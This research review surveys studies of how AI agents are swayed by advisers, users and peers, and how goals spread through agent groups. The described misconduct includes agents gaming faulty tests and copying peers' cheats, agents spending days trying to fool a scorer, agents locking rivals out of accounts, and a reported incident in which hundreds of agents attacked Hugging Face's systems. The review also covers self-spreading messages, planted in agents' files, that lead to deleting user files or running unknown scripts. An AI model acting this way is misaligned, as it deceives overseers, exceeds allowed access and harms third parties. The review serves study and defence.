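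Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. If λ is close to 1, a recommendation is good evidence that the product is good. If λ is close to 0 and the commission is large, the speaker would recommend the product even if it were bad, so the listener learns almost nothing about its quality.

The models rated each speaker's trustworthiness, the payment, and the product. For four large models without built-in reasoning, the product ratings correlated at 0.79 to 0.91 with those the ideal listener would have derived from the model's other ratings. They correlated even more strongly with human participants' ratings, at 0.92 to 0.94. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, scored lower, with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33.

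Correlations between the models' judgments and the ideal listener's fell below 0.2 when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were given 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but none exceeded 0.31. This may mean that models do not take motives into account unless the prompt mentions them. However, a sponsorship message also describes the product, and a sensible reader would use that description, which the ideal listener does not use. Wu and colleagues did not compare the models with people on this task, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

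### Honest and malicious advisers

Rating a recommendation is also different from acting on one. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), six models acted as agents on 24 tasks, each with one right outcome:

- In four web tasks, the agent had to find a safe download of a video game among pages copied from real sites, some of which carried viruses.
- In ten shopping tasks, it chose among four listings for the same kind of item, one of them a real scam.
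- In ten coding tasks, it chose among four proposed changes to a program. One fixed a security flaw, and the others only appeared to fix it or added new flaws.

Before each decision, an adviser played by GPT-5 gave the agent a suggestion. The adviser knew the right answer and had hidden instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. In one shopping task, the malicious adviser praised a rust-free 1969 convertible at half the price of the other cars. The honest adviser warned that this price was suspiciously low.

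| Task | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Coding | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Malicious advice lowered the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, and honest advice raised it by 19.9. In the shopping tasks, agents with a malicious adviser did slightly worse than if they had picked a listing at random. All six models (Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8) did worse on average with the malicious adviser. Doing well without an adviser was not a reliable sign that a model would resist bad advice.

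The results for individual models are unreliable because there were few tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on the web tasks but only from 70% to 60% on the coding tasks. Each web task accounts for 25 percentage points. The overall drop is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but it comes from only one adviser and 24 tasks.

Some trust in the adviser was reasonable, since the agents had no record of its past advice and most suggestions that agents receive are presumably well meant. But the models seem to have been able to tell bad advice from good. Robinson and colleagues had them rate the advised action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal), and the ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious suggestions and 0.54 for honest ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash separated the two most sharply and also lost the least to the malicious adviser, but Grok 4.5 rated bad advice almost as low as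 Gemini did and still lost 37 points.

These averages don't prove that agents followed advice they had rated as bad. An agent might have rejected the bad suggestions it recognized and followed only those it misjudged. A better test is to make the agent act on its own ratings.

### Turning judgements into decisions

Robinson and colleagues built a program, which they call a vigilance harness, that queries the model three times in separate contexts. The first query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. The second asks for a rating v of that action without showing the adviser's wording. The third omits the advice and asks what the agent would do.

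The harness then updates its trust in the adviser, which starts at 0.5. With the settings in the study, trust after one message works out as

trust = 0.5 + v × |v| ÷ 4

The harness follows the adviser if trust is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. Otherwise it uses the agent's own choice. For these models, τ averages about 0.7. At that threshold, the harness ignores advice rated 0.8, which raises trust to only 0.66. A single suggestion has to be rated about 0.9 for the harness to follow it.

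The study also tried a simpler remedy, a warning in the system prompt that the suggestion might be helpful or manipulative.

| Remedy | Success with malicious adviser | Success with honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness gave much more protection than the warning for about the same loss of good advice. But an agent that ignored every adviser would have succeeded 71% of the time, so the harness protected agents largely by making them rely on themselves. If more than about two thirds of advisers were honest, agents would succeed more often with no remedy. That calculation treats a missed bargain as being as bad as a virus, so a cautious user might still want the harness.

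Results with τ set to 0.5 are more informative about the models' judgement, because the harness then follows any single suggestion the model rates above zero. In the shopping tasks, success with a malicious adviser rose from 22% to 58%, while success with an honest one stayed at about 92%. In the coding tasks, success with a malicious adviser rose from 41% to 55%, again without reducing success with an honest one. So the models had useful judgement that they were not acting on, and using it made them better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to take advice.

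The harness depends on the models' ratings, and it worked less well on the web tasks. There, the models rated even the right page at only 0.05 on average, apparently because everything around it looked dangerous. With τ at 0.5, their success with an honest adviser fell from 83% to 33%.

It is less clear why the agents didn't use their judgement without help. Robinson and colleagues blame naive trust, perhaps a result of training that rewards pleasing users. But in the harness, the query that produced the rating left out the adviser's arguments. Reading those arguments may have impaired the agents' judgement, in which case they were not simply ignoring what they knew.

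### Users who push back

Basta and colleagues studied pressure from users and directly measured how well models distinguish correct objections from incorrect ones. They first found questions that a model answered the same way four times, either always correctly or always wrongly. A simulated user then disagreed, pushing a wrong answer if the model had been right and the right answer if it had been wrong. The wording was the same in both cases, so a model could tell them apart only by reconsidering the question or, when the user cited a book, by recognising the source.

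| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Discrimination (d') |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | at most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53–81% | below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55–97% | below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96–100% | too near the ceiling to estimate |

The ranges cover different kinds of pressure. Simply asking a model to double-check its answer had much less effect, with Llama, for example, giving up only 4% of its correct answers.

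Citing a textbook was the most effective appeal. Compared with plain disagreement, it made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. This is surprising because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have judged the corrections better.

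Stronger wording did little to make models concede more often, and the two GPT-6 models conceded less often to more forceful statements. When the pressure rose over several turns, models were nearly always most likely to concede at the first challenge.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models to accept false answers to 1,236 yes-or-no questions. They argued for up to four turns and checked the model's answer separately after each one. Llama 3.2 3B, the least resistant model, kept only 3.5% of its answers, and 82.5% of its changes came at the first turn. GPT-4o-mini kept 72% overall but only 43% on medical questions. Larger models were not always more resistant, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 kept 49% of its answers and the 72-billion version kept 33%. Getting models to state their confidence made them change their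 answers sooner.

Further training on examples of successful persuasion raised resistance to 98.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 36% to 79% for Mistral 7B, but left the Llama models below 14%. However, Huang and colleagues argued only for false answers. A model that rejected every challenge would have scored perfectly, so these figures don't show whether the training helped the models tell correct challenges from incorrect ones.

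Basta and colleagues tested whether their own remedy made models better at telling right users from wrong ones, or only more reluctant to concede. They instructed models to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to re-check an answer, and to change it only if the re-check or a sound argument supported the change. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut concessions to users who were right from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to concede without getting better at telling the two apart, and Ministral 3B hardly changed. The instruction worked better than both an ordinary prompt and a simple warning not to agree too easily only for Llama, and only when users cited a source.

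The likely reason is that the instruction requires better evidence without giving the model any new way to get it. When a model re-checks a question it has already answered wrongly four times, it mostly relies on the same knowledge. Such an instruction will therefore tend to preserve the model's wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

Telling models to be open-minded has the opposite effect. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, told Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini to be open-minded to various degrees and then showed them arguments about professional ethics. More open-minded agents changed their views more often, both towards the position that had won an earlier human debate and away from it. So in these studies, instructions about how trusting to be mainly changed how readily the models accepted what they were told.

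Clear rules about actions worked better. In the customer-support test, the policy allowed account changes only when a system message confirmed the user's identity. Llama and four other models never made an unauthorised change. Ministral 3B was the main exception, making the change in 36% of conversations in which an unverified user claimed authority. Robinson's agents had no such rule or trusted check and had to weigh the adviser's arguments themselves. This difference may explain why models that yield easily in conversation can still be reliable when a rule determines what to do, while more capable models fall for a bad bargain.

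### Whether reasoning helps

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven models try to persuade one another, and tested some of them both with and without reasoning. When the recipient had first answered a factual question correctly, switching on its reasoning reduced the rate of successful persuasion by 3.4 percentage points on average. The reduction was 10.4 points when the persuader also showed its own reasoning.

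Reasoning also helped the persuader when the recipient could see it, raising the success rate by about 21 points. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text, usually of the same length.

| What the persuader added to its message | Recipients persuaded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Its own reasoning | 66% |
| Meaningless padding | 62% |
| Random text | 62% |
| Its conclusion, repeated | 71% |
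| Another model's reasoning | 32% |

Recipients evidently responded much more to length and repetition than to logic. But they did not ignore the content completely. Adding another model's reasoning, which may not have fitted the persuader's conclusion, made the message less persuasive than adding nothing.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, whose reasoning models took less account of motives. Telling GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step also made them move further towards the other player's number in the circles game. But the tasks were very different. A model with some knowledge of chemistry can rework a chemistry question and find that its first answer still holds. It can't rework a blurred picture of circles in the same way, and reasoning may just give it reasons to defer to the other player. If so, reasoning protects a recipient mainly when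 the recipient can check the claim. Nobody has yet tested this by varying only whether the claim can be checked.

### Whether a changed stance changes behaviour

A model may change its stated opinion without acting differently afterwards. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about subjects such as online privacy, then gave them an unrelated coding or web research task, mostly using the small model gpt-4.1-nano. The agents spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16% more sites after persuasive messages than after neutral ones.

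It is doubtful that persuasion caused this. Agents took 83 seconds on average with no extra messages, 61 after neutral messages and 96 after persuasive ones, so the neutral messages may have shortened the research at least as much as the persuasive ones lengthened it. The effect was also similar whether or not the agent had changed its position, and the kinds of agent that were easier to persuade did not change their behaviour more. Even without any particular persuasive tactic, gpt-4.1-nano switched sides and stayed there in 52% of trials, which suggests that its initial position was not very stable.

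A stance stated just before the task did seem to affect how much an agent searched. When Jeong and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the agent believed a claim, it made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 when the prompt said it disbelieved the claim. This is relevant to goal contagion because text already in an agent's context may influence it whether or not anyone persuaded the agent to accept it. But merely searching more or less than usual does not amount to adopting a goal.

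### Agents compared with people

People usually give advice too little weight. In the circles game, they moved 34% of the way towards the advice, while the two models, when told to reason step by step, moved more than 60% of the way in three of the four conditions. A large move was not necessarily a mistake, since the adviser had the easier pictures. But Robinson's agents also followed advice too readily, which clearly harmed them. The popular belief that people are gullible seems to describe these models better than it describes people.

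In other ways people and AI agents are more alike. People also don't always use the judgement they have, as the experiments on repeated claims found, and long messages full of claims persuade them too. Random text would probably persuade few people, though.

The tests with agents also leave out what may be people's best protection, which is finding out later that someone lied and remembering it. Most of these agents dealt with one adviser or user for a single task or conversation and never learned how the advice turned out. An agent that kept a record of each adviser across sessions might do much better.

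Most of the studies used models that are small or now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Only Robinson's and Basta's teams tested models from 2026, with mixed results. The GPT-6 models were much better than the others at telling a good correction from a bad one, which suggests that newer models may filter better. But the malicious adviser misled recent models too, including Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has run both tests on the same models, so we can't tell whether the adviser would also mislead the GPT-6 models.

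## Experiments on goals spreading through groups of AI agents

An agent that adopts a bad goal does limited harm if the goal stops there. The goal spreads only if the agent passes it on in a form that the next agent will accept. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the most thorough study of this so far, which included the whale experiment and tested agents in two settings.

### A coding team and a chain of brief meetings

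In the coding team of six, each agent ran for 30 turns. The agent with a cause to spread could message all five teammates in some runs but only one in others, so the cause had to pass through that teammate to reach the rest. The causes were the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country (China, America or Germany) and the dominance of AI over humans.

Just before the end, the researchers warned each teammate that its context was about to disappear and gave it one more turn to save whatever mattered to it. The judge read only the memory file, so an agent that had talked at length about whales but saved notes about its code did not count as a convert.

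The chain was closer to a large, loose network of strangers. Two agents, each on its own nearly empty computer, talked for ten turns each. The researchers had written a message into the first agent's SOUL.md, a file that is loaded into the system prompt. After the meeting they deleted the conversation and kept only the files. When the message asked for an action, the second, fresh agent counted as a carrier only if its files now held both the message and instructions likely to make it spread the message when it next started up. Each carrier then met new agents. If five of ten fresh agents became carriers, each of those five met two more at the next step. The share converted at each step estimates the transmission probability.

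### Harmful and harmless goals

In the coding team, harmless causes spread with every model tested, except that DeepSeek V3.2 did not save the AI welfare cause to its memory file, apparently because it used the file badly. The AI dominance cause spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted any cause when it had to pass through a single teammate first.

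Gemini agents that adopted AI dominance as a goal often wrote scripts to keep the cause going, and discussed "purging" teammates who had not joined. In just one run out of 20, an agent went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted it.

Harmful causes spread less, probably because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a harmful message has to get past this training at every step. But this protection depends on the agent recognising the harm. The researchers also tested messages in the chain that asked for an action: advertising a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly tagging code files, deleting a user's files, or running an installation script from an unknown source. Claude Haiku 4.5 never spread an openly harmful ideology, yet all four messages spread among Haiku agents because each presented the action as useful or routine. Some agents read the installation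 script before running it. A message meant to make agents leak secrets failed completely on Haiku.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had taken up harmless causes in the coding team, but in the chain it resisted all four action messages. Even when the researchers planted one in its SOUL.md, it refused to spread the message, deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant. Both objected to instructions to copy a message onwards, even if the rest of the message was harmless. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI dominance in the coding team, but it was about as easy to infect with the action messages as the much smaller Haiku, so more capable models aren't always more resistant.

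### How messages changed as they spread

Many ideological messages kept spreading after they had lost their original point. A message about AI rights became a custom of treating each new agent as real, and the part about rights disappeared. A message about American dominance turned into a reminder that agents depend on Linux and certain computer chips. One about AI supremacy softened until the agents carrying it were waiting for humans to set their goals. The researchers measured this change by asking the carriers questions designed to bring out the ideology. In some chains, the answers showed less and less of it, while the share of infected agents stayed about the same.

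One cause was that agents retold the message in their own words and tended to make it more acceptable, just as people distort rumours by retelling them. The other was that each fresh agent already had a SOUL.md with general advice about being helpful and careful, and often kept that advice and merged the message with it.

The messages that lasted told agents to copy the text exactly. This kept the content intact but also made the messages easier to recognise, since ordinary requests from colleagues rarely include instructions to copy them. Agents sometimes made copying errors, and in runs of 20 steps some altered versions were later more infectious than the originals. The researchers had removed all other files to make the changes easier to follow, so we don't know whether the same would happen among agents with real work to do.

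### Idle agents, busy agents and warned agents

Agents were easiest to infect when they had no task and their SOUL.md file said only that their identity was not yet defined. Having a task reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents woke up to an unfinished project and forgot to pass the message on. A definite personality did not make agents safe either. One agent playing a pirate installed the software and promised, in character, to pass the message on.

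Telling agents that they had joined a social network made them much more suspicious of whoever contacted them. The researchers then built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where messages had to spread through public posts. Some posts infected the first reader, but none of those readers wrote a post that infected anyone else, because other posts competed for attention and the agents' own versions of the message were too diluted. Only a script that directly overwrote the reader's SOUL.md file had partial success. About 60% of Gemini 3 Flash agents passed it on once, compared with about 5% of GPT-5.4 agents and no Haiku agents. But an agent that had run the script needed no further persuasion, so this was partly an ordinary computer virus.

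A short warning worked best. It told agents that some of their peers carried self-spreading ideas, and that they should refuse any request to take an action and pass the request on. This stopped the action messages completely. The researchers then tried to defeat the warning with more than 150 new messages, tested on Haiku over 15 generations, but none got past the first recipient. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the carrier to clean up its own files.

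The experiment included only bad messages, though, so we can't tell whether the warning helped agents distinguish bad messages from good ones or just made them less willing to accept any message. Legitimate messages can also ask agents to do something and pass it on, such as "The test server is down, please tell the others." An agent that refused such requests would work poorly with others.

### When a goal keeps spreading

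The chain experiments allow a rough calculation of how much resistance a population would need. Among agents infected with the action messages, 88% had the message in SOUL.md and passed it on in 55% of their meetings. The other 12% had it in some other file and passed it on in 17%, usually because they overlooked it or ignored it when they woke up. The average transmission probability is therefore

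p = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

Suppose each carrier meets k fresh agents, and a share v of all agents is immune. The average number of new carriers that each carrier produces is

R = kp(1 − v)

The goal tends to spread if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1. With ten contacts and no immunity, R is about 5, so more than about 80% of agents (1 − 1/5) must be immune to bring it below 1. The table compares this case with a message that succeeds only one time in twenty.

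| Contacts per carrier | Immune share needed if p = 0.50 | Immune share needed if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | none |
| 10 | 80% | none |
| 50 | 96% | 60% |

Filtering that looks good in a single meeting may therefore be inadequate for an agent that meets many others. The formula also assumes that immune agents are scattered at random. If immunity depends on the model, one company's agents may all be immune while another's all adopt the goal.

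The figure of 0.50 is much too high for ordinary conversation, partly because the researchers had refined these messages too and kept only those that survived five meetings in a row. They also measured spread mostly in the two models on which they had refined the messages. The agents had little else to do, were already connected to a carrier, and could rewrite their own system prompts. When Papadopoulos and colleagues moved the causes from the coding team to the chain without refining them again, AI dominance and German dominance failed to convert even the first agent.

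However, an attacker could also refine messages and might use techniques for breaking a model's safety training that the researchers left out. So 0.50 is a reasonable figure for a determined attack on a susceptible model, but some attacks could exceed it.

Resistance from recipients only partly explains why the message didn't spread further. When carriers with the message in SOUL.md failed to pass it on, about half the failures occurred because the carrier never properly tried. When carriers did try, recipients accepted about 71% of the time (55 out of 77). Forgetfulness accounts for much of the limit on spread in this experiment, and better memory would presumably reduce it.

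### Copying a colleague's cheat

Agents can also influence their peers without trying to persuade them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. The instructions forbade code written just to get past a test.

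Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (counting each agent once per round) and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the table gives results for that model. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
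| A notice that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and no teammates' work yet | 33% |
| One teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

In many of the experiments Vaid planted the teammate's code, so seeing it almost certainly caused the cheating. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

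Agents seem to have copied both because acceptance implied permission and because the teammate's code showed them how to pass. Changing only the label affected how many agents copied, and agents often cited the acceptance as their reason. But a third of them still cheated after seeing code that the reviewer had rejected. Inferring permission can be reasonable, since a new employee might well conclude that nobody cares about a written rule if the team keeps accepting work that breaks it.

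Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three more rounds. Cheating was more common among agents with a cheating neighbour (44%) than among the rest (2%). This comparison may exaggerate the neighbours' influence, because some problems may have led a whole neighbourhood to cheat. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%.

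The agents had not clearly acquired a lasting aim to cheat. All 3,055 followed the rule on a second problem in the networks. In smaller experiments, the habit did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. But most of the effect disappeared when the conversation was wiped and a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the figures were 39% and 32%. The messages in the chain experiment survived such wipes because agents had saved them.

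Another study found a different pattern of resistance. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to trick the program that graded their code. They then showed other agents five submissions that these models had written for different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 74% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 73%, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-5.5. Because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted here and Claude Opus 4.7 did not, a model's resistance in one experiment seems a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

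Hu and colleagues also found that agents copied a trick more often when it looked like normal testing software than when it was an unexplained command to stop the program. Over a chain of agents, honest solutions usually diluted the cheating, but on hard problems, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating could persist or grow. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the agents copying the code also added comments justifying the trick, and these became more numerous and more persuasive along the chain.

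### Drift in social games

Peers may also change an agent's general manner without passing on any particular goal. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), agents played more than 3,500 three-player games. In each of five rounds, the players talked and then chose whether to cooperate or exploit the others. Before and after the game, the researchers asked an ordinary player yes-or-no questions about its character. Its opponents were either two players with the same instructions, or one told to value other people's welfare and one told to win by any means, including lies.

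The table shows the change in the ordinary player's scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Agreeableness, similar opponents | Agreeableness, mixed opponents | Psychopathy, similar opponents | Psychopathy, mixed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +17 | +35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +9 | +16 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

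For Llama and DeepSeek, about half of the change happened without a malicious opponent, so competition alone was enough to make them describe themselves as nastier. The other two models hardly changed on these traits. The scores measure what an agent says about itself with the game still in its context, so a model that has just spent five rounds as a ruthless competitor may still be playing that role when it answers the questionnaire.

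Repeating the system prompt during play often made matters worse, and Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points when this was done. The prompt described the agent as a competitive game player, which makes this less surprising. Adding reminders of the agent's original good qualities cut the fall to 6 points. However, Chang and colleagues took the reminders from the same set of statements as the questionnaire, so an agent could score well by repeating what it had just read.

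### A committed minority

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), twelve agents judged whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. They met in pairs and remembered their last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always voted to dismiss, to test whether an honest group's behaviour could predict its response to such an attack.

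They used the honest rounds to measure how often agents dismissed the alert after seeing between zero and five dismissals. They then looked for a dismissal rate that would sustain itself. Suppose 4 of the 12 agents always dismiss the alert and the 8 honest agents dismiss it 65% of the time. Agents then see a dismissal in about (8 × 0.65 + 4) ÷ 12, or 77%, of encounters. If seeing that many dismissals leads honest agents to dismiss the alert 65% of the time, their rate will stay at 65%.

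The forecasts were very close.

| Committed agents | Forecast dismissal rate among honest agents | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

This was not a hard test, because a constant guess of 65% would also have come within the five-point margin the researchers had set. A more useful finding was that the group's average behaviour returned close to its original level after the committed agents left, even when they had stayed for 30 rounds. The honest agents had been adjusting to the agents around them and had not become committed themselves.

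This experiment tests conformity, as Asch's line-judgment studies did, more than persuasion. Under the instructions, agents would gain points for matching a partner and lose points for differing, and the main alert was a borderline case that was not clearly wrong to dismiss. The experiment also used only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Letting the honest agents share their reasons made them less responsive to the attackers, but in one comparison it also made them dismiss more alerts before any attack, so the group reached the danger level sooner.

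### Rival persuaders in a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of small social networks of 18 to 42 agents, using 55 policy statements. With one persuader, 53% of the GPT-4o agents moved clearly towards the statement and ended up in favour of it. When a second persuader argued the opposite, agents finished much closer to the view the model gives when asked without any context. People also seem harder to sway when they hear both sides.

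Agents that merely relayed a persuader's position had some influence, but usually about a tenth or less of the influence of the persuader's own posts. These are correlations, since the researchers did not randomly assign who saw each post. They also gave each agent its starting opinion, so some of the opinion change may be agents drifting out of an assigned role.

The agents rarely mentioned changing their minds. Only about one in 500 of their messages announced a reversal, and about one in eight softened a position. The study also measured opinions separately after every round, and someone monitoring only the messages would miss much of the change those measurements showed.

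### Liars, lone witnesses and rival goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests whether agents can be wary of bad sources without ignoring good ones. In one experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could notice contradictions because the reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

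Another experiment tested the opposite ability, learning from other agents. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

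An agent that distrusted everyone might do well with the lying scout but would ignore the colleague with the crucial fact. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so it appears to be better at telling reliable claims from unreliable ones, not just slower to accept what it hears. The other models' failures in the group task, though, may be partly failures to speak up rather than to listen. Anthropic concludes that all its models understand that sources have their own motives but don't reliably act on this unless prompted. Robinson's experiments with malicious advisers suggested much the same about models from several companies.

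Agents can also hold on to their goals too stubbornly. Anthropic told each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without mentioning the other agents. They soon assumed that the others were sabotaging them and fought back by locking rivals out of their accounts and writing programs that kept shutting down the rivals' work. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

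In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a speed contest, and the losers gave up the programming language their user had asked for. This is one of the few cases in these experiments where a peer used a practical reason to talk an agent out of its own firm task. Giving up the language may have been sensible, but the agent favouring Rust had privately looked for a contest that seemed neutral and that Rust would probably win.

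### Copying compared with being persuaded

Agents seem to copy a peer's conduct much more readily than they adopt a goal through argument. Nearly every Luna agent cheated after a single cheat was accepted, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues had to refine messages over generations before they spread reliably. The cheat helped Vaid's agents pass tests they were already trying to pass, while the agents that took up the whale cause had to set aside their existing task. An agent checking for strange new goals might therefore notice a manifesto about whales but miss a colleague's bad shortcut. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents already misbehaving may be especially open to such influence, because it helps them justify what they are doing.

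Agents that could already see another agent cheating were no more likely to copy it when the cheater also recommended it. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat, and 53 of 84 did so when the cheater also recommended it in the team chat. The number fell to 18 when an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the chat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

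Warnings also worked against persuasion, and more completely, perhaps because a message containing instructions to spread it is easy to describe in advance. A general warning against learning from colleagues is much harder to write, since the point of putting agents in a team is for them to learn from each other.

The experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from copying itself. A direct test would expose identical agents to the same new goal in two ways. Some would watch a peer quietly work towards it, and others would hear the peer argue for it. Researchers would then delete the conversations and check which agents still pursued the goal.

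## Records of agent populations outside designed experiments

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Unlike in the experiments so far, researchers did not plant a carrier or refine a message. But there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many agents would have attacked without hearing from the others.

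### The message board

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

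On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting replies and requests of their own. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof for any task without doing the task. However, a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the proof. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

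Early on 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. The "over 90%" figure covers 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board before the attack began, so it excludes any that left soon after looking at the board. Some of the 533 may have taken part only briefly.

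An agent on the board could read messages from hundreds of others, so this 90% is not the probability that a single message won an agent over. If each message had only a 5% chance of doing so, and the chances were independent, 50 messages would win over 92% of agents. Agents could therefore have reached the 90% figure while ignoring nearly every message they read.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each agent expressed, of which there could be several. They did not have time to check the labels carefully.

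| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain access or credentials that the group could share | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

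Nearly all of the agents in this incident wanted something that might help with their own task, like the agents in Vaid's experiments, which copied a cheat that got them past a test. But attacking Hugging Face was a new goal that most agents in the incident took from their peers. The mistaken belief that made the attack seem worthwhile also circulated on the board. The incident therefore counts as goal contagion, although most agents seem to have adopted the new goal as a step towards one they already had.

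Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. Agents gave away discoveries that had taken them hours, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to learn something for the group. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". The first agent wrote that its gut was against the experiment, but apparently went ahead. Cotra (2026), in *the hugging face attack surprised me*, writes that agents pressured each other into such sacrifices "in a very human way".

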